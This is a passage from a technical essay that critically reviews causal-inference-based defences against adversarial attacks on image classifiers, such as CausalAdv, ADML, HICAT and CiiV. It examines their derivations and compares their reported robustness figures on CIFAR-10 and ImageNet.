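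A shortage of training data is a stronger rival explanation. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved, for a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, that training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training an accurate one. The leading network on CIFAR-10 fits this, since it was trained on a vast number of extra pictures. Ilyas and colleagues answer a different version of the idea, in which attackers exploit accidental patterns in a limited training set. Such patterns would not help a network classify new pictures, but the patterns in their mislabelled collection did. Their result is compatible with Schmidt's. Networks may rely on fragile patterns because those are easy to learn from the available pictures, and may need many more pictures to do without them.

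Crawford and colleagues add a cause that lies in the network itself. Bugs tend to lie in narrow dips in the loss, where a slight further change to the picture restores the right answer. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that still work after small changes to them, cut the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make fragile features harder to alter, which took an average change of about 3/255 with or without the method, compared with about 13/255 after adversarial training. With sharpness-aware minimisation, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was still below 1%. Vulnerability therefore has at least two sources, and a method that reduces one may not reduce the other.

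### Are people immune?

The last step of the causal argument is that people resist these attacks because they use causal features. Kilbertus and colleagues draw on psychological research suggesting that people simulate physical events in their heads. They conjecture that this makes people robust, but they did not show attacked pictures to anyone.

People seem immune to adversarial images partly because of how researchers define the problem. Researchers choose perturbation budgets small enough that people barely notice the change, so a perturbation that also fooled people would usually count as too large. Ilyas and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that a fragile pattern can predict the label as well as a tail or a pair of ears can, and that relying on it looks like a mistake only by a human standard of which pictures are alike.

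Adversarial changes can affect people too. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures for less than a tenth of a second and found that they made more mistakes when pixel values had been altered by up to 32/255. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in 2023. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the copy altered to make a classifier label it "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2/255.

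These effects are tiny compared with the drop in an undefended network's accuracy, so people and networks clearly differ. But the perturbations were made using networks, and they would be unlikely to push people in the intended direction if they only exploited faults in those networks. Human resistance also doesn't have to come from a preference for causes. People use context too, and would more readily take a blurred brown shape for a cow in a field than on a beach. They may resist faint perturbations because they give little weight to faint patterns, causal or not.

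## What do causal terms add to adversarial training?

A defence can work even if the causal account behind it is doubtful, so the defences that grew out of that account need testing in their own right. Most of them keep adversarial training and add a term to its loss. If robust accuracy then rises, the causal reasoning may explain the gain. But the term may also work as regularisation, an extra constraint during training that stops a network from fitting its training images too closely. To tell which, it helps to find the step in each method that needs the causal assumption and see how much of the gain depends on it.

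The finished classifiers are ordinary networks that give the same output every time, which makes AutoAttack a reasonable test of them.

### Content, style and a writer's habits

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) start from a causal graph in which two hidden variables, content (C) and style (S), cause a picture X. They assume that content and style are independent. Content also causes the label Y. Style covers everything else that shapes the picture, such as texture, and has no effect on the label. An attacker then adds a perturbation that depends on the picture, the label and the network's weights.

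In this graph, style and label are independent, but they become correlated once someone sees the picture. Suppose half of a set of handwritten digits are 7s and half are 1s. Half the writers put a short stroke, or flag, at the top of their 1s, and this habit has nothing to do with which digit they write. A picture with a stroke at the top is equally likely to be a 7 by a writer who flags their 1s, a 7 by a writer who doesn't, or a flagged 1, so the chance of a 7 is two in three. That chance falls to one in two if the writer is known to flag their 1s, and rises to 100% if the writer is known not to. The correlation arises because either a 7 or the habit of flagging 1s could explain the stroke.

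Zhang and colleagues write the probability of each label as an average over styles:

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) · P(Y | X, s).

For the stroke, this gives 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. They argue that a faint perturbation cannot noticeably change the style, the first factor, so attackers must exploit the second, the link between style and label in a given picture. Networks are vulnerable because they rely too heavily on that link.

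The graph doesn't support this conclusion very well. The correlation in the example is not an error that training should remove, because anyone who knew the writer's habit would be right to use it. The graph also can't represent the cow on grass, because there the place affects both the animal and the background, which makes content and style dependent.

Zhang and colleagues cite the mislabelled-picture experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as support. But the networks in that experiment learned faint patterns that could predict the labels of new pictures on their own. If style is independent of content, a pattern that reflects only style cannot predict those labels, so under the graph's definitions these fragile patterns would have to carry content.

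### Turning the graph into a loss

Ideally, the label would depend on the picture in the same way with and without an attack, both overall and for each style. Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, so Zhang and colleagues replace the aim with a sum of ordinary losses:

minimise E( L(f(x + δ), y) + γ · L(f(x), y) + λ · [ L(g(s(x + δ)), y) + β · L(g(s(x)), y) ] ).

Here δ is the perturbation that PGD finds, f is the classifier, s(x) is the estimated style of the picture, and g is a second classifier that predicts the label from style. The numbers γ, λ and β weight the terms. With λ and γ at zero, only the first term remains, which is ordinary PGD adversarial training. CausalAdv-M adds the style term to it. CausalAdv-T replaces the label in the first term with the network's own prediction for the unaltered picture, and without the style term it becomes TRADES. Anything CausalAdv adds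 to these two methods must therefore come from the second classifier.

That classifier needs an estimate of style, which nobody has labelled. A network of this kind turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes each class score as a weighted sum of them. Zhang and colleagues treat the directions in the representation that affect the scores as content, and the directions at right angles to them, which the first classifier ignores, as style. In a standard ResNet-18 the representation has 512 numbers and the ten class scores depend on at most ten directions, which leaves at least 502 for style. The procedure does not check whether these directions describe texture or lighting.

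The split guarantees independence only if the representation follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Without that assumption, two quantities can be uncorrelated and still dependent. For example, if one takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the other is its square, their correlation is zero, yet the first determines the second. The numbers in a ResNet-18's representation are averages of non-negative values, so the Gaussian assumption is at best approximate.

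Independence also conflicts with the second classifier's training objective. If both classifiers label 80% of pictures correctly, they must agree on at least 60% of pictures, whereas two independent classifiers would agree on about 10% if the ten classes were equally common. The better g predicts the label from style, the less independent the two parts can be. In practice, the term trains the leftover directions to carry the correct label, even under attack.

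A second Gaussian assumption deals with the endless number of possible styles. It says that styles scatter around an estimated average μ with the same variance σ² in every direction. If the second classifier is linear, with weights wⱼ for class j, its average loss is then at most

log Σⱼ exp( (wⱼ − w_y) · μ + (σ²/2) · ‖wⱼ − w_y‖² ).

The last term raises the score of every wrong class. With σ = 1 and weights a distance of 2 apart, it adds 2, so the correct class needs a higher score to come out on top. This is a sensible way to train any classifier on noisy features, whether or not the noise represents style.

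### CausalAdv under attack

The table gives percentage accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, best checkpoint | 20 steps of PGD, best checkpoint | 20 steps of PGD, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.56 | 51.92 | 46.38 |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.42 | 54.44 | 51.82 |
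| TRADES | 81.39 | 53.64 | 52.80 |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22 | 54.55 | 53.64 |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, CausalAdv-M gained 2.5 points under attack and lost 3.1 points on ordinary pictures. TRADES, which has no causal term, gained 1.7 points and lost only 2.2. When Zhang and colleagues added the style term to TRADES, it gained another 0.9 points. The largest effect came late in training. Between the best and last checkpoints, ordinary adversarial training lost 5.5 points to overfitting and CausalAdv-M lost 2.6, as would be expected if the causal term acted as a regulariser.

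In AutoAttack tests on a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, the causal terms raised robust accuracy modestly, from 49.58% to 51.56% when added to ordinary adversarial training and from 52.46% to 54.09% when added to TRADES. In the same comparison, hypersphere embedding, which rescales a network's features and weights to a fixed length, reached 53.74% without any causal argument.

The derivation also explains little of the gains. The version that scored 54.44% in the table uses a neural network as its second classifier, and the Gaussian bound does not apply to such a network. The linear version, which the bound covers, scored 53.36%. A loss that followed the derivation more closely scored 52.98% under PGD, although it did slightly better than the 54.44% version under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The 54.44% was also the best result among five strengths of the style term, and the other four gave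 between 53.16% and 53.65%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the last ResNet-18 checkpoint. They added the full CausalAdv loss to the quantity that PGD maximises, so that the attack also targeted the second classifier. Accuracy fell only from 51.82% to 51.68%, which suggests that attacking the training loss is not much more effective than the usual attack. But the test is weak, because only the first classifier determines the label and effort spent on the second is largely wasted. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy much further, to 48.05%. There is no 100-step figure for ordinary adversarial training to compare this with, so the AutoAttack results are the better guide to the size of the gain.

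A direct test of the causal idea would give the second classifier random directions, or the whole representation, instead of the supposed style. If the gain remained, the content–style split would not have contributed to it. The existing ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, only compare training with and without the whole style term.

### Matching clean and attacked pictures

CausalAdv is designed to make attacked pictures look like clean ones to the network, a goal that doesn't require a causal graph. In *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, Levi and colleagues (2022) pursue the same goal with a method from domain adaptation, the study of how to move a classifier from one kind of data to another. They treat clean and attacked pictures as two domains and train the network to represent both so similarly that they become hard to tell apart. They report that adding this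 to adversarial training improves accuracy on both attacked and clean pictures.

In 2022, Qibing Ren and colleagues gave the same idea a causal form in DICE, short for domain-attack invariant causal learning. In their graph, an attack changes the domain but not the causal relation between picture and label, so they train the network to find a relation that holds in both domains. They also applied DICE to "delusive" attacks, which add faint noise to training pictures so that networks learn little of use from them. The causal assumption justifies searching for a stable relation, but it doesn't guarantee that the relation found is causal. A non-causal pattern that survives the attacks used in training, as a strong background cue might, would also hold in both domains.

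### Treating the perturbation as a drug

Several defences use tools from econometrics, such as instrumental variables. *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (Lee, Kim and Ro, 2023) uses double machine learning, which estimates the effect of a treatment when something else influences both the treatment and the outcome. Lee, Kim and Ro had noticed that defended networks of different designs were weak on the same classes, even with better training methods. Their method, ADML, tries to measure how strongly perturbations affect a network's predictions and then reduce that effect.

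A medical example shows how the original technique works. Suppose doctors give older patients more of a drug. Two 40-year-olds take 3 and 5 milligrams and have blood pressures of 134 and 130. Two 60-year-olds take 5 and 7 milligrams and have blood pressures of 150 and 146. A straight line fitted to all four patients rises by 3 for each milligram, as if the drug raised blood pressure.

Double machine learning first predicts both the dose and the blood pressure from age. It predicts 4 milligrams and 132 for the younger pair, and 6 milligrams and 148 for the older pair. It then compares how far the actual doses and blood pressures differ from these predictions. In each pair, the patient who took one milligram more than predicted has a blood pressure 2 below the prediction, so each milligram lowers blood pressure by 2. To keep overfitted predictions from biasing the estimate, the analyst fits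 them on one half of the data, estimates the effect on the other half, and then swaps the halves.

In ADML, the picture x takes the place of age, the perturbation t is the treatment, and the network's prediction is the outcome. PGD supplies the perturbations, and only those that make the network answer wrongly count as treatments. The estimated effect is

θ̂ = E( −(1/p − 1) · ∂f(x + t)/∂t ).

The derivative measures how quickly the prediction changes as the perturbation changes. In theory, p is the probability of that perturbation given the picture. Lee and colleagues approximate p by the network's confidence in the wrong label.

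Reducing θ̂ directly would take too much computation. They therefore replace the derivative with the difference between the outcomes with and without the perturbation, and then turn that difference into two ordinary losses:

τ · L(f(x + t), y) + L(f(x), y), with τ = 1/p − 1.

τ is 0.11 when the network is 90% confident in the wrong label, 1 at 50% and 2.3 at 30%, so attacks that only just succeed count most. Lee and colleagues start with a network that has already had adversarial training and apply this loss during ten extra passes over the training data. In each batch, they apply the usual defence loss, such as PGD training or TRADES, to half the pictures, and the new loss to the successfully attacked pictures in the other half.

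The reported gains are large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 55.6% under AutoAttack and from 83.1% to 84.5% on ordinary pictures. Lee and colleagues tried ADML with eight network designs and four defences, and it improved the AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 in 31 of the 32 combinations. With synthetic training pictures, a WideResNet-28-10 rose from 64.0% to 70.5%, about three points below the best entry on RobustBench in April 2026, which is a larger network.

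But none of this needs causal methods. An analyst has to predict a patient's blood pressure without the drug because nobody can observe the same patient with and without it at the same moment. With a network, a researcher can run both the clean picture and the attacked one and subtract the results, and there is no hidden influence to remove. The method's final loss also lacks the leftover differences that define double machine learning. It only adds extra training on failures, with more weight on the close calls.

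The ablations support the same conclusion. When Lee and colleagues included unsuccessful perturbations alongside successful ones, ResNet-18 scored 49.2%, no better than before the extra training, so the ten extra passes alone cannot explain the gain. When they kept only the successful perturbations but stopped splitting the data, it scored 51.0%, so most of the gain depended on the split. In econometrics, the split keeps the data used for the predictions apart from the data used for the estimate. That separation soon disappears in ADML, because one network trains on both halves and a picture can fall in either half as training goes on. The split also changes which pictures receive which loss, which may be why it helps.

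ADML also widened the gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack. For ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training scored 51.9% under PGD and 49.5% under AutoAttack, a gap of 2.4 points. With ADML, the scores were 60.8% and 55.6%, a gap of 5.2 points. For VGG-16, an older design, the gap grew from 1.8 points to 7.2. Part of the improvement under PGD therefore came from making PGD less effective, and an adaptive attack might remove some of the AutoAttack gain as well.

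The second concerns θ̂ itself. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ADML shrank θ̂ about fiftyfold for the transformer DeiT-B/16, but robust accuracy at 4/255 rose by only 6.5 points, from 34.0% to 40.5%. Since such a large reduction had so little effect, θ̂ is a poor measure of what makes the network vulnerable. It is also proportional to the gradient, so it would shrink even if the defence merely hid useful gradients from the attacker.

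### Backgrounds that help

The most recent method in this line, from June 2026, concerns backgrounds. It builds on inverse adversarial training, which alters each picture in the opposite direction to an attack, making the network more confident in the correct label. The network is then trained to match its output for the attacked picture to its output for this easier one.

In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Grad-CAM heat maps, which show the regions that most affect a prediction, and found that making pictures easier shifted the network's attention from the object to the background. Their earlier method, DHAT, addressed this by subtracting the background's contribution from the target.

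This seems to have been too crude. Luo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from 50 pictures in each ImageNet class and measured the change in accuracy. Accuracy fell for many classes, but for others it hardly changed or even rose. Their new method, HICAT, therefore adjusts how much of the background it subtracts for each picture.

To make that decision, they take a trained classifier's confidence in the correct label, q, and measure it again after replacing the object with random noise, which gives q′. The bias score is

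b = (s⁺ − s⁻) / (s⁺ + s⁻ + ξ),

where s⁺ is q − q′ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, s⁻ is q′ − q if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and ξ is a constant that prevents division by zero. Before adversarial training starts, a small network learns to predict b from the picture. HICAT converts the prediction b̂ into a weight, w = (1 − b̂)/2, and corrects the target scores:

z* = z − w · z_B.

Here z is the list of class scores for the easier picture, and z_B is the list for its background alone. Suppose the whole picture scores 6 for "cow" and 2 for "horse", and the background alone scores 3 and 0. With w = 0, the target stays at 98% "cow". With w = 1, the scores become 3 and 2, and the target falls to 73%. Another term pushes the class scores away from the direction of the background's scores, most strongly when b̂ is close to zero.

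If ξ is tiny, the bias score b records only whether removing the object lowers the classifier's confidence, which it should do for most pictures. One of s⁺ and s⁻ is always zero, so b is almost exactly +1 or −1. Suppose the classifier labels two photographs of cows with 90% confidence, and replacing the cow with noise lowers that to 60% in one and 1% in the other. Both photographs get a score of +1 and a weight of 0, although the classifier relies mostly on the background in the first and not at all in the second.

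A WideResNet-28-10 trained with HICAT scored 54.56% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 53.10% for DHAT and 52.17% for UIAT, the inverse training method that HICAT and DHAT build on. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 85.92%, two percentage points above DHAT. On ImageNet at 4/255, the AutoAttack score rose from 41.70% to 42.85%. HICAT still outperformed three other methods when Luo and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 24/255 and the number of attack steps to 500, and it also did better against perturbations made for other networks. Each training epoch took about 9% longer than with TRADES.

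Luo and colleagues come closer than the others to isolating the supposedly causal part. With w fixed at 0.5 for every picture, the network scored 52.99%. An average weight for each class raised this to 53.73%, and a separate weight for each picture gave the full 54.56%. But if most bias scores are positive, the adaptive weights average less than 0.5, and some of the gain could come from subtracting less background everywhere. Training with a small fixed weight would test this. Subtracting the background also makes some targets less certain, as in the cow example, and less certain targets can help adversarial training without any causal modelling. Zhang and colleagues gave this reason for using the network's own predictions as targets in CausalAdv-T.

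There is better evidence that the boundary between object and background matters. When Luo and colleagues replaced the Grad-CAM heat maps with masks from SAM, a large model that outlines objects, robust accuracy rose to 56.10%. The improvement may have come from sharper boundaries or from useful information in SAM's own training, and it is still hard to tell which.

HICAT aims to keep a background that helps predict the label and subtract one that misleads, so its criterion is usefulness, which is not really causal. Choosing backgrounds this way is arguably better than removing everything non-causal, since Moayeri and colleagues showed experimentally that a reliable non-causal cue can raise accuracy under attack.

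### How large are the gains?

All the figures below are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, as reported by each method's developers.

| Method | Network | Starting point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-M | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD adversarial training | 49.58 | 51.56 |
| CausalAdv-T | WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 52.46 | 54.09 |
| ADML | ResNet-18 | PGD adversarial training | 49.5 | 55.6 |
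| ADML | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD adversarial training | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| HICAT | WideResNet-28-10 | UIAT | 52.17 | 54.56 |
| HICAT | WideResNet-28-10 | DHAT | 53.10 | 54.56 |

Methods with no causal claim achieve similar gains. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains a network to withstand small harmful changes to its own weights as well as to the image. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, AWP raised ResNet-18's score from 49.5% to 54.0%, a larger gain than CausalAdv or HICAT achieved on their own networks. Adding ADML to AWP raised the score to 59.7%, so ADML contributes something that AWP does not, whether or not the causal explanation for it is right.

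The results for AWP also depend heavily on who trains the network. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained with AWP, Lee and colleagues report 56.8% under AutoAttack, while Luo and colleagues report 51.90%. Both use the same dataset, budget and network design, yet the 4.9-point difference is more than twice the gain from CausalAdv or HICAT in any row of the table. Lee and colleagues' AWP network also outperforms HICAT.

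A similar discrepancy affects the most striking claim for HICAT. Using 200,000 synthetic pictures, it reportedly scores 61.32%, nearly matching the 61.38% of a method that used 100 million. The same comparison lists a third method, which used a million synthetic pictures, at 57.52%, but Lee and colleagues report 61.1% for what appears to be the same network, with almost identical accuracy on ordinary pictures. If the other baselines are also too low, HICAT's advantage in training data is smaller than it looks.

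## Can interventions and instrumental variables remove spurious features?

Double machine learning requires a record of the confounders, which are whatever influences both the treatment and the outcome, such as a patient's age. Nobody has such a record for the faint patterns that attackers exploit. Instrumental variables, another technique from econometrics, can estimate a causal effect even when the confounder is unknown, and several defences are based on this idea. Other methods intervene directly, by changing the background of a training picture or switching off part of the network.

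### Living near a college

A well-known example of an instrumental variable comes from the economist David Card's 1993 work on schooling and pay. People with more schooling earn more, but part of the difference comes from family background, which affects both. Card used the distance to the nearest college as the instrument, because a nearby college makes it easier to stay in education but should affect pay only through schooling.

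An instrumental variable has to meet three conditions. It must change X, the supposed cause (schooling). It must be independent of the confounder (family background). And it must affect Y, the outcome (pay), only through X.

Suppose that each year of schooling adds 2 to a person's pay, in thousands of dollars a year, and that a well-off family adds another 10 directly. A nearby college adds two years of schooling, and so does a well-off family. With equal numbers of people in each group, the averages are:

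| Family | Nearest college | Years of schooling | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | Far | 12 | 24 |
| Poorer | Near | 14 | 28 |
| Well-off | Far | 14 | 38 |
| Well-off | Near | 16 | 42 |

A straight line fitted to all four groups rises by 4.5 for each year of schooling, more than twice the true effect, because its slope also includes the effect of family help on pay. The instrument gives the right answer without any information about families. People near a college average 15 years of schooling and a pay of 35, while people far from one average 13 years and 31. Dividing the difference in pay, 4, by the difference in schooling, 2 years, gives an effect of 2 per year.

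This relies on the college having no other effect on pay. If towns with colleges also paid everyone 3 more, people near a college would average 38 and the estimate would be 3.5. A researcher could not detect the mistake from the figures for schooling and pay.

### Masks that imitate the eye

Tang, Tao and Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, argue that the fragile patterns attackers exploit are confounding effects. For example, handwritten 1s contain many vertical edges, so a network may learn to count vertical edges instead of recognising the whole digit. Changing a few edges is much easier for an attacker than redrawing the digit.

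In their general argument, Tang and colleagues assume that a permitted perturbation cannot change the causal effect P(Y | do(X)), because it is too faint to change what the picture shows. They conclude that if the prediction changes, the confounding part must have changed. This in effect defines "confounding" as anything that a faint perturbation can alter, including the texture of a cow's coat, which is causal. They accuse Ilyas and colleagues of circular reasoning for using adversarial images to identify non-robust features, but their own argument has much the same problem.

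They also built a set of images of triangles, squares and circles scattered with small blocks, whose colour matched the shape 80% of the time. PGD attacks on an ordinary network mostly recoloured the blocks, while attacks on a network with their defence changed the shapes. The attack budget was 128/255, sixteen times the usual one and enough to repaint whole blocks. The defence can evidently stop a network from relying on a coarse non-causal cue, but the experiment doesn't show whether the faint patterns in real photographs are also non-causal.

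The defence, CiiV (causal intervention by instrumental variable), uses a set of nine masks as its instrument. The masks imitate the human retina, where light receptors are densest near the centre of gaze. Each mask keeps every pixel near a chosen point and drops pixels at random further out, dropping more as the distance grows. The chosen points are spread across the picture. CiiV also adds random noise between −0.9 and 0.9 to the picture, sets negative results to zero, and averages three such copies. Tang and colleagues compare this step to the way eyes adjust to different levels of light.

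The causal part is a penalty during training. Let α be the share of the picture that a mask leaves visible. Tang and colleagues assume that the network's response to the object grows in proportion to α, while the confounding part stays constant:

response = α · D + c.

Here D is the response to the object in full view and c is the confounding part. For two masks i and j, the penalty is

| αⱼ · responseᵢ − αᵢ · responseⱼ | = |αⱼ − αᵢ| · |c|.

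Suppose D is 10, c is 2, and the two masks show 60% and 90% of the picture. The responses are 8 and 11, and the penalty is |0.9 × 8 − 0.6 × 11| = 0.6. Without the confounding part c, the responses would be 6 and 9 and the penalty would be zero, so training against the penalty should shrink c. CiiV computes the penalty on the network's internal features and adds it to the ordinary classification loss, and this training requires no attacked pictures.

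### Do the masks qualify as an instrument?

The masks are independent of any confounder, because a computer draws them without looking at what the picture contains.

It is harder to say whether masks affect the outcome only through the causal part of the picture. A mask can influence the prediction only through the masked picture, but the same is true of any change to the input, so this alone cannot separate objects from confounders. The separation has to rest on assuming that a mask scales the response to the object and leaves the confounding part unchanged. That seems wrong, since a mask that hides part of a cow's surroundings also hides some of the grass. Tang and colleagues say in an appendix that adversarial patterns are local and collapse when the mask changes, which contradicts the constant c in their equation.

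They add that their assumption covers only fragile confounders, not meaningful ones such as the keyboard that usually appears next to a monitor, because an attacker with a small budget couldn't add or erase a keyboard. CiiV therefore favours patterns that survive masking and noise over patterns that don't, even though some of the fragile patterns will be causal.

The outcome in CiiV is also unusual because it is the network's own prediction. Family background can affect pay directly, but the prediction depends only on the picture, the random noise and the network's weights, so no hidden confounder can affect it by another route. Using the true label instead wouldn't help. A photograph of a frog has the same label under every mask, so the instrument would appear to have no effect.

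Finally, the masks seem too alike for the penalty to work as derived. Under Tang and colleagues' formula, each of the nine masks leaves about 95% of a CIFAR-10 picture visible and drops fewer than three in ten pixels even at the farthest corner. With D at 10, c at 2 and masks that show 94% and 96%, the penalty is only 0.04. When the masks show nearly equal shares, the penalty mostly measures whether the network responds similarly to two noisy versions of one picture. Training for this is reasonable, but it doesn't require an instrument.

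An experiment on CIFAR-100 fits this reading. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, an undefended network scored 0.0%, while the masks and noise without the penalty gave 18.32%. Adding the supposedly causal penalty raised accuracy to 23.05%, so about four-fifths of the robust accuracy was already present without it.

### CiiV under attack

The table gives the percentage accuracy that Tang and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is for an attack that limits the total size of the change (the ℓ2 norm) to 0.5.

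| Method | Built-in random noise | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 per value | AutoAttack, total size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | No | 83.94 | 43.18 | 55.46 |
| Randomised smoothing | Yes | 83.44 | 40.10 | 75.02 |
| CiiV | Yes | 86.89 | 43.23 | 82.48 |
| CiiV with PGD adversarial training | Yes | 81.35 | 54.21 | 78.97 |

At 8/255, CiiV matches adversarial training without training on any attacked pictures. Together the two methods score 54.21%, which is 11 points above adversarial training alone and a larger gain than those reported for CausalAdv, ADML or HICAT. CiiV does less well on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and somewhat larger pictures. It scores 8.73% there on its own, compared with 13.52% for adversarial training and 19.30% for both together.

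The 82.48% is the most surprising figure. Under the attack with a total limit, CiiV lost 4.4 points, while adversarial training lost 28.5. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the picture and here combines ten noisy copies, lost only 8.4. It has no causal part, so the high scores seem to be linked to the noise.

Noise could produce these results in two ways. First, training with noise can make a network less sensitive to small changes, such as one with a total size of 0.5, which moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.3/255 if spread evenly. Second, noise can mislead an attacker who computes the gradient for a single random draw. This could happen here because Tang and colleagues build the masks and the random brightness changes into the network as a layer.

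Their appendix gives some reason to suspect the second explanation. They varied the number of noisy copies that CiiV averages before it classifies a picture. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell with each added copy, from 57.25% with one to 37.87% with five, while ordinary accuracy rose from 82.44% to 88.29%. Tang and colleagues suggest that less averaging suppresses more confounding patterns. But averaging makes the output less random, so accuracy under attack would also fall if it came partly from randomness interfering with the attack.

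An attack that averaged its gradient over many draws could settle the question, but Tang and colleagues don't report one. They list the four attacks in standard AutoAttack and say that the budget was the only setting. AutoAttack's separate version for random defences does average the gradient.

Their other checks do not settle the question. PGD reduces CiiV's accuracy to zero at very large budgets, which rules out complete gradient masking but not partial masking. CiiV also did very well against attacks that use no gradients from the network, but these attacks were extremely weak. One of them, SPSA, left an undefended network with 68.60% accuracy at twice the usual budget, while ten PGD steps at the usual budget reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.04%.

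In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained their own CiiV networks. A WideResNet-34-10 scored 34.20% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with the 38.24% that Tang and colleagues report for the same design. AlexNet, a much older network, scored 26.33%, and 70.24% when the attack had a total limit. The WideResNet was also nearly five points more accurate on ordinary pictures than Tang and colleagues' version, so the training settings probably differed. These results partly confirm that CiiV resists standard AutoAttack, but no one has yet tested it against an attack designed for its noise. Until someone does, it is too early to be confident in the 82.48%, which is an upper limit and could fall a long way.

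### An instrument made by the attack

Kim, Lee and Ro, who also developed ADML, tried instrumental variables in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023). They examine the features in the last convolutional layer of an adversarially trained network, close to the final decision. The treatment is the features of an attacked picture. The instrument, Z, is the difference between those features and those of the clean picture. The outcome is a set of "causal features" that would lead the rest of the network to the correct label.

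The relationship between these is not a straight line, so dividing one difference by another won't work. Kim and colleagues use a more general condition, which is that subtracting the right effect leaves a remainder that can't be predicted from the instrument. In the schooling example, the right effect is 2 for every year of schooling, and subtracting it from each person's pay leaves an average of 5 both near a college and far from one. Subtracting 4.5 per year instead leaves an average of −32.5 near a college and −27.5 far from one.

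Kim and colleagues turn this condition into a contest between two small networks:

minimise over h, maximise over g: E( error(h) · g(Z) ).

The network h outputs features that should restore the correct label, and g is trained to find a function of the instrument that still correlates with h's errors. An extra term keeps g's output close to the feature changes that real attacks cause.

After training, the features from h led to the correct label much more often than the attacked features did. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that h has found causal features, but it is weak evidence because the method adds the output of h to the features of the clean picture. If h always returned zero, the clean features would remain, and the ResNet-18 in this experiment labels clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly 82.0% of the time.

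Kim and colleagues test whether their instrument meets the conditions. It clearly changes the treatment, since the correlation between the two is between 0.7 and 0.9. But they don't show that it is independent of the confounders. Their evidence is that the network keeps some accuracy under attack, which doesn't bear on independence. PGD computes its perturbation from the picture, the correct label and the network's weights, so the instrument depends on the fragile patterns that Kim and colleagues list among the possible confounders.

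They also checked whether the instrument affects the outcome directly. They passed only the feature difference through the rest of the network and got 0.0% accuracy on all three datasets. They took this as a sign that the difference can't help to predict the label. But random guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, so if the difference never leads the network to predict the correct class, it must contain information about which class is correct.

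The network h can't serve as a defence, because it needs the clean picture as well as the attacked one. Kim and colleagues therefore look for a faint change to each training picture that makes the network's prediction match the one from h's features. Their defence, CAFE, adds a training loss term that pulls the prediction for the attacked picture towards the prediction from these features. CAFE closely resembles inverse adversarial training, which creates a helpful picture without an instrument.

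CAFE improved the AutoAttack score in all 45 combinations of five defences, three network designs and three datasets, by between 0.6 and 3.9 points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised ordinary adversarial training from 43.0% to 46.2% and HELP, the strongest of the five defences, from 47.4% to 48.5%. Gains this consistent suggest the extra term is useful. But the same three researchers' ADML work, published the same year, reports 49.5% for ordinary adversarial training on the same network design and dataset. That is higher than any of their ResNet-18 results with CAFE, so details of the training recipe matter more than the causal term.

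Hua and colleagues' method, CausalIB, uses random noise inside the network as its instrument. It builds on the information bottleneck, which trains a network to keep only the information about the picture that it needs for the label. CausalIB adds noise to the features and penalises the network when its response per unit of noise differs between draws. Like the masks in CiiV, the noise is independent of the picture, but nothing ensures that it acts only on causal features. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, CausalIB scored 35.89% against a twenty-step PGD attack, compared with 22.81% for the bottleneck alone and 61.20% for adversarial training. Hua and colleagues acknowledge the gap and propose combining their method with adversarial training.

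### Changing the scene

If confounding affects a visible feature, such as the background, a researcher can intervene on that feature directly. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) does this with BigGAN, a network that generates a picture of any requested ImageNet class from random numbers. Shifting the network's internal values in certain directions changes the viewpoint or background, and the same shift has a similar effect for every class.

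Mao and colleagues generate pictures with random shifts, drawn in the same way for every class, so that viewpoint and background predict the class less well. They then train a classifier on a mixture of real and generated pictures.

They also trained on generated pictures without the shifts, a control that most causal defences lack. A ResNet-18 trained only on ImageNet scored 20.48% on ObjectNet, the collection of household objects in unusual places. Adding unshifted pictures gave 20.63%, and adding shifted ones gave 22.07%. ImageNet-C contains pictures with noise, blur, fog and other damage. Its error score, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, was 87.16 with ImageNet alone, 86.48 with unshifted pictures and 74.68 with shifted ones. Extra generated data therefore explains very little of the gain. But the shifted pictures are also more varied, and variety could help whether or not it breaks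 a spurious correlation.

The theory behind the method is less convincing. It places P(y | do(x)) within an interval of width 1 − P(x | z), where z is the intervention, and the aim is to choose interventions that narrow the interval. But any particular image has a tiny probability under any intervention, so the interval always runs from almost 0 to almost 1.

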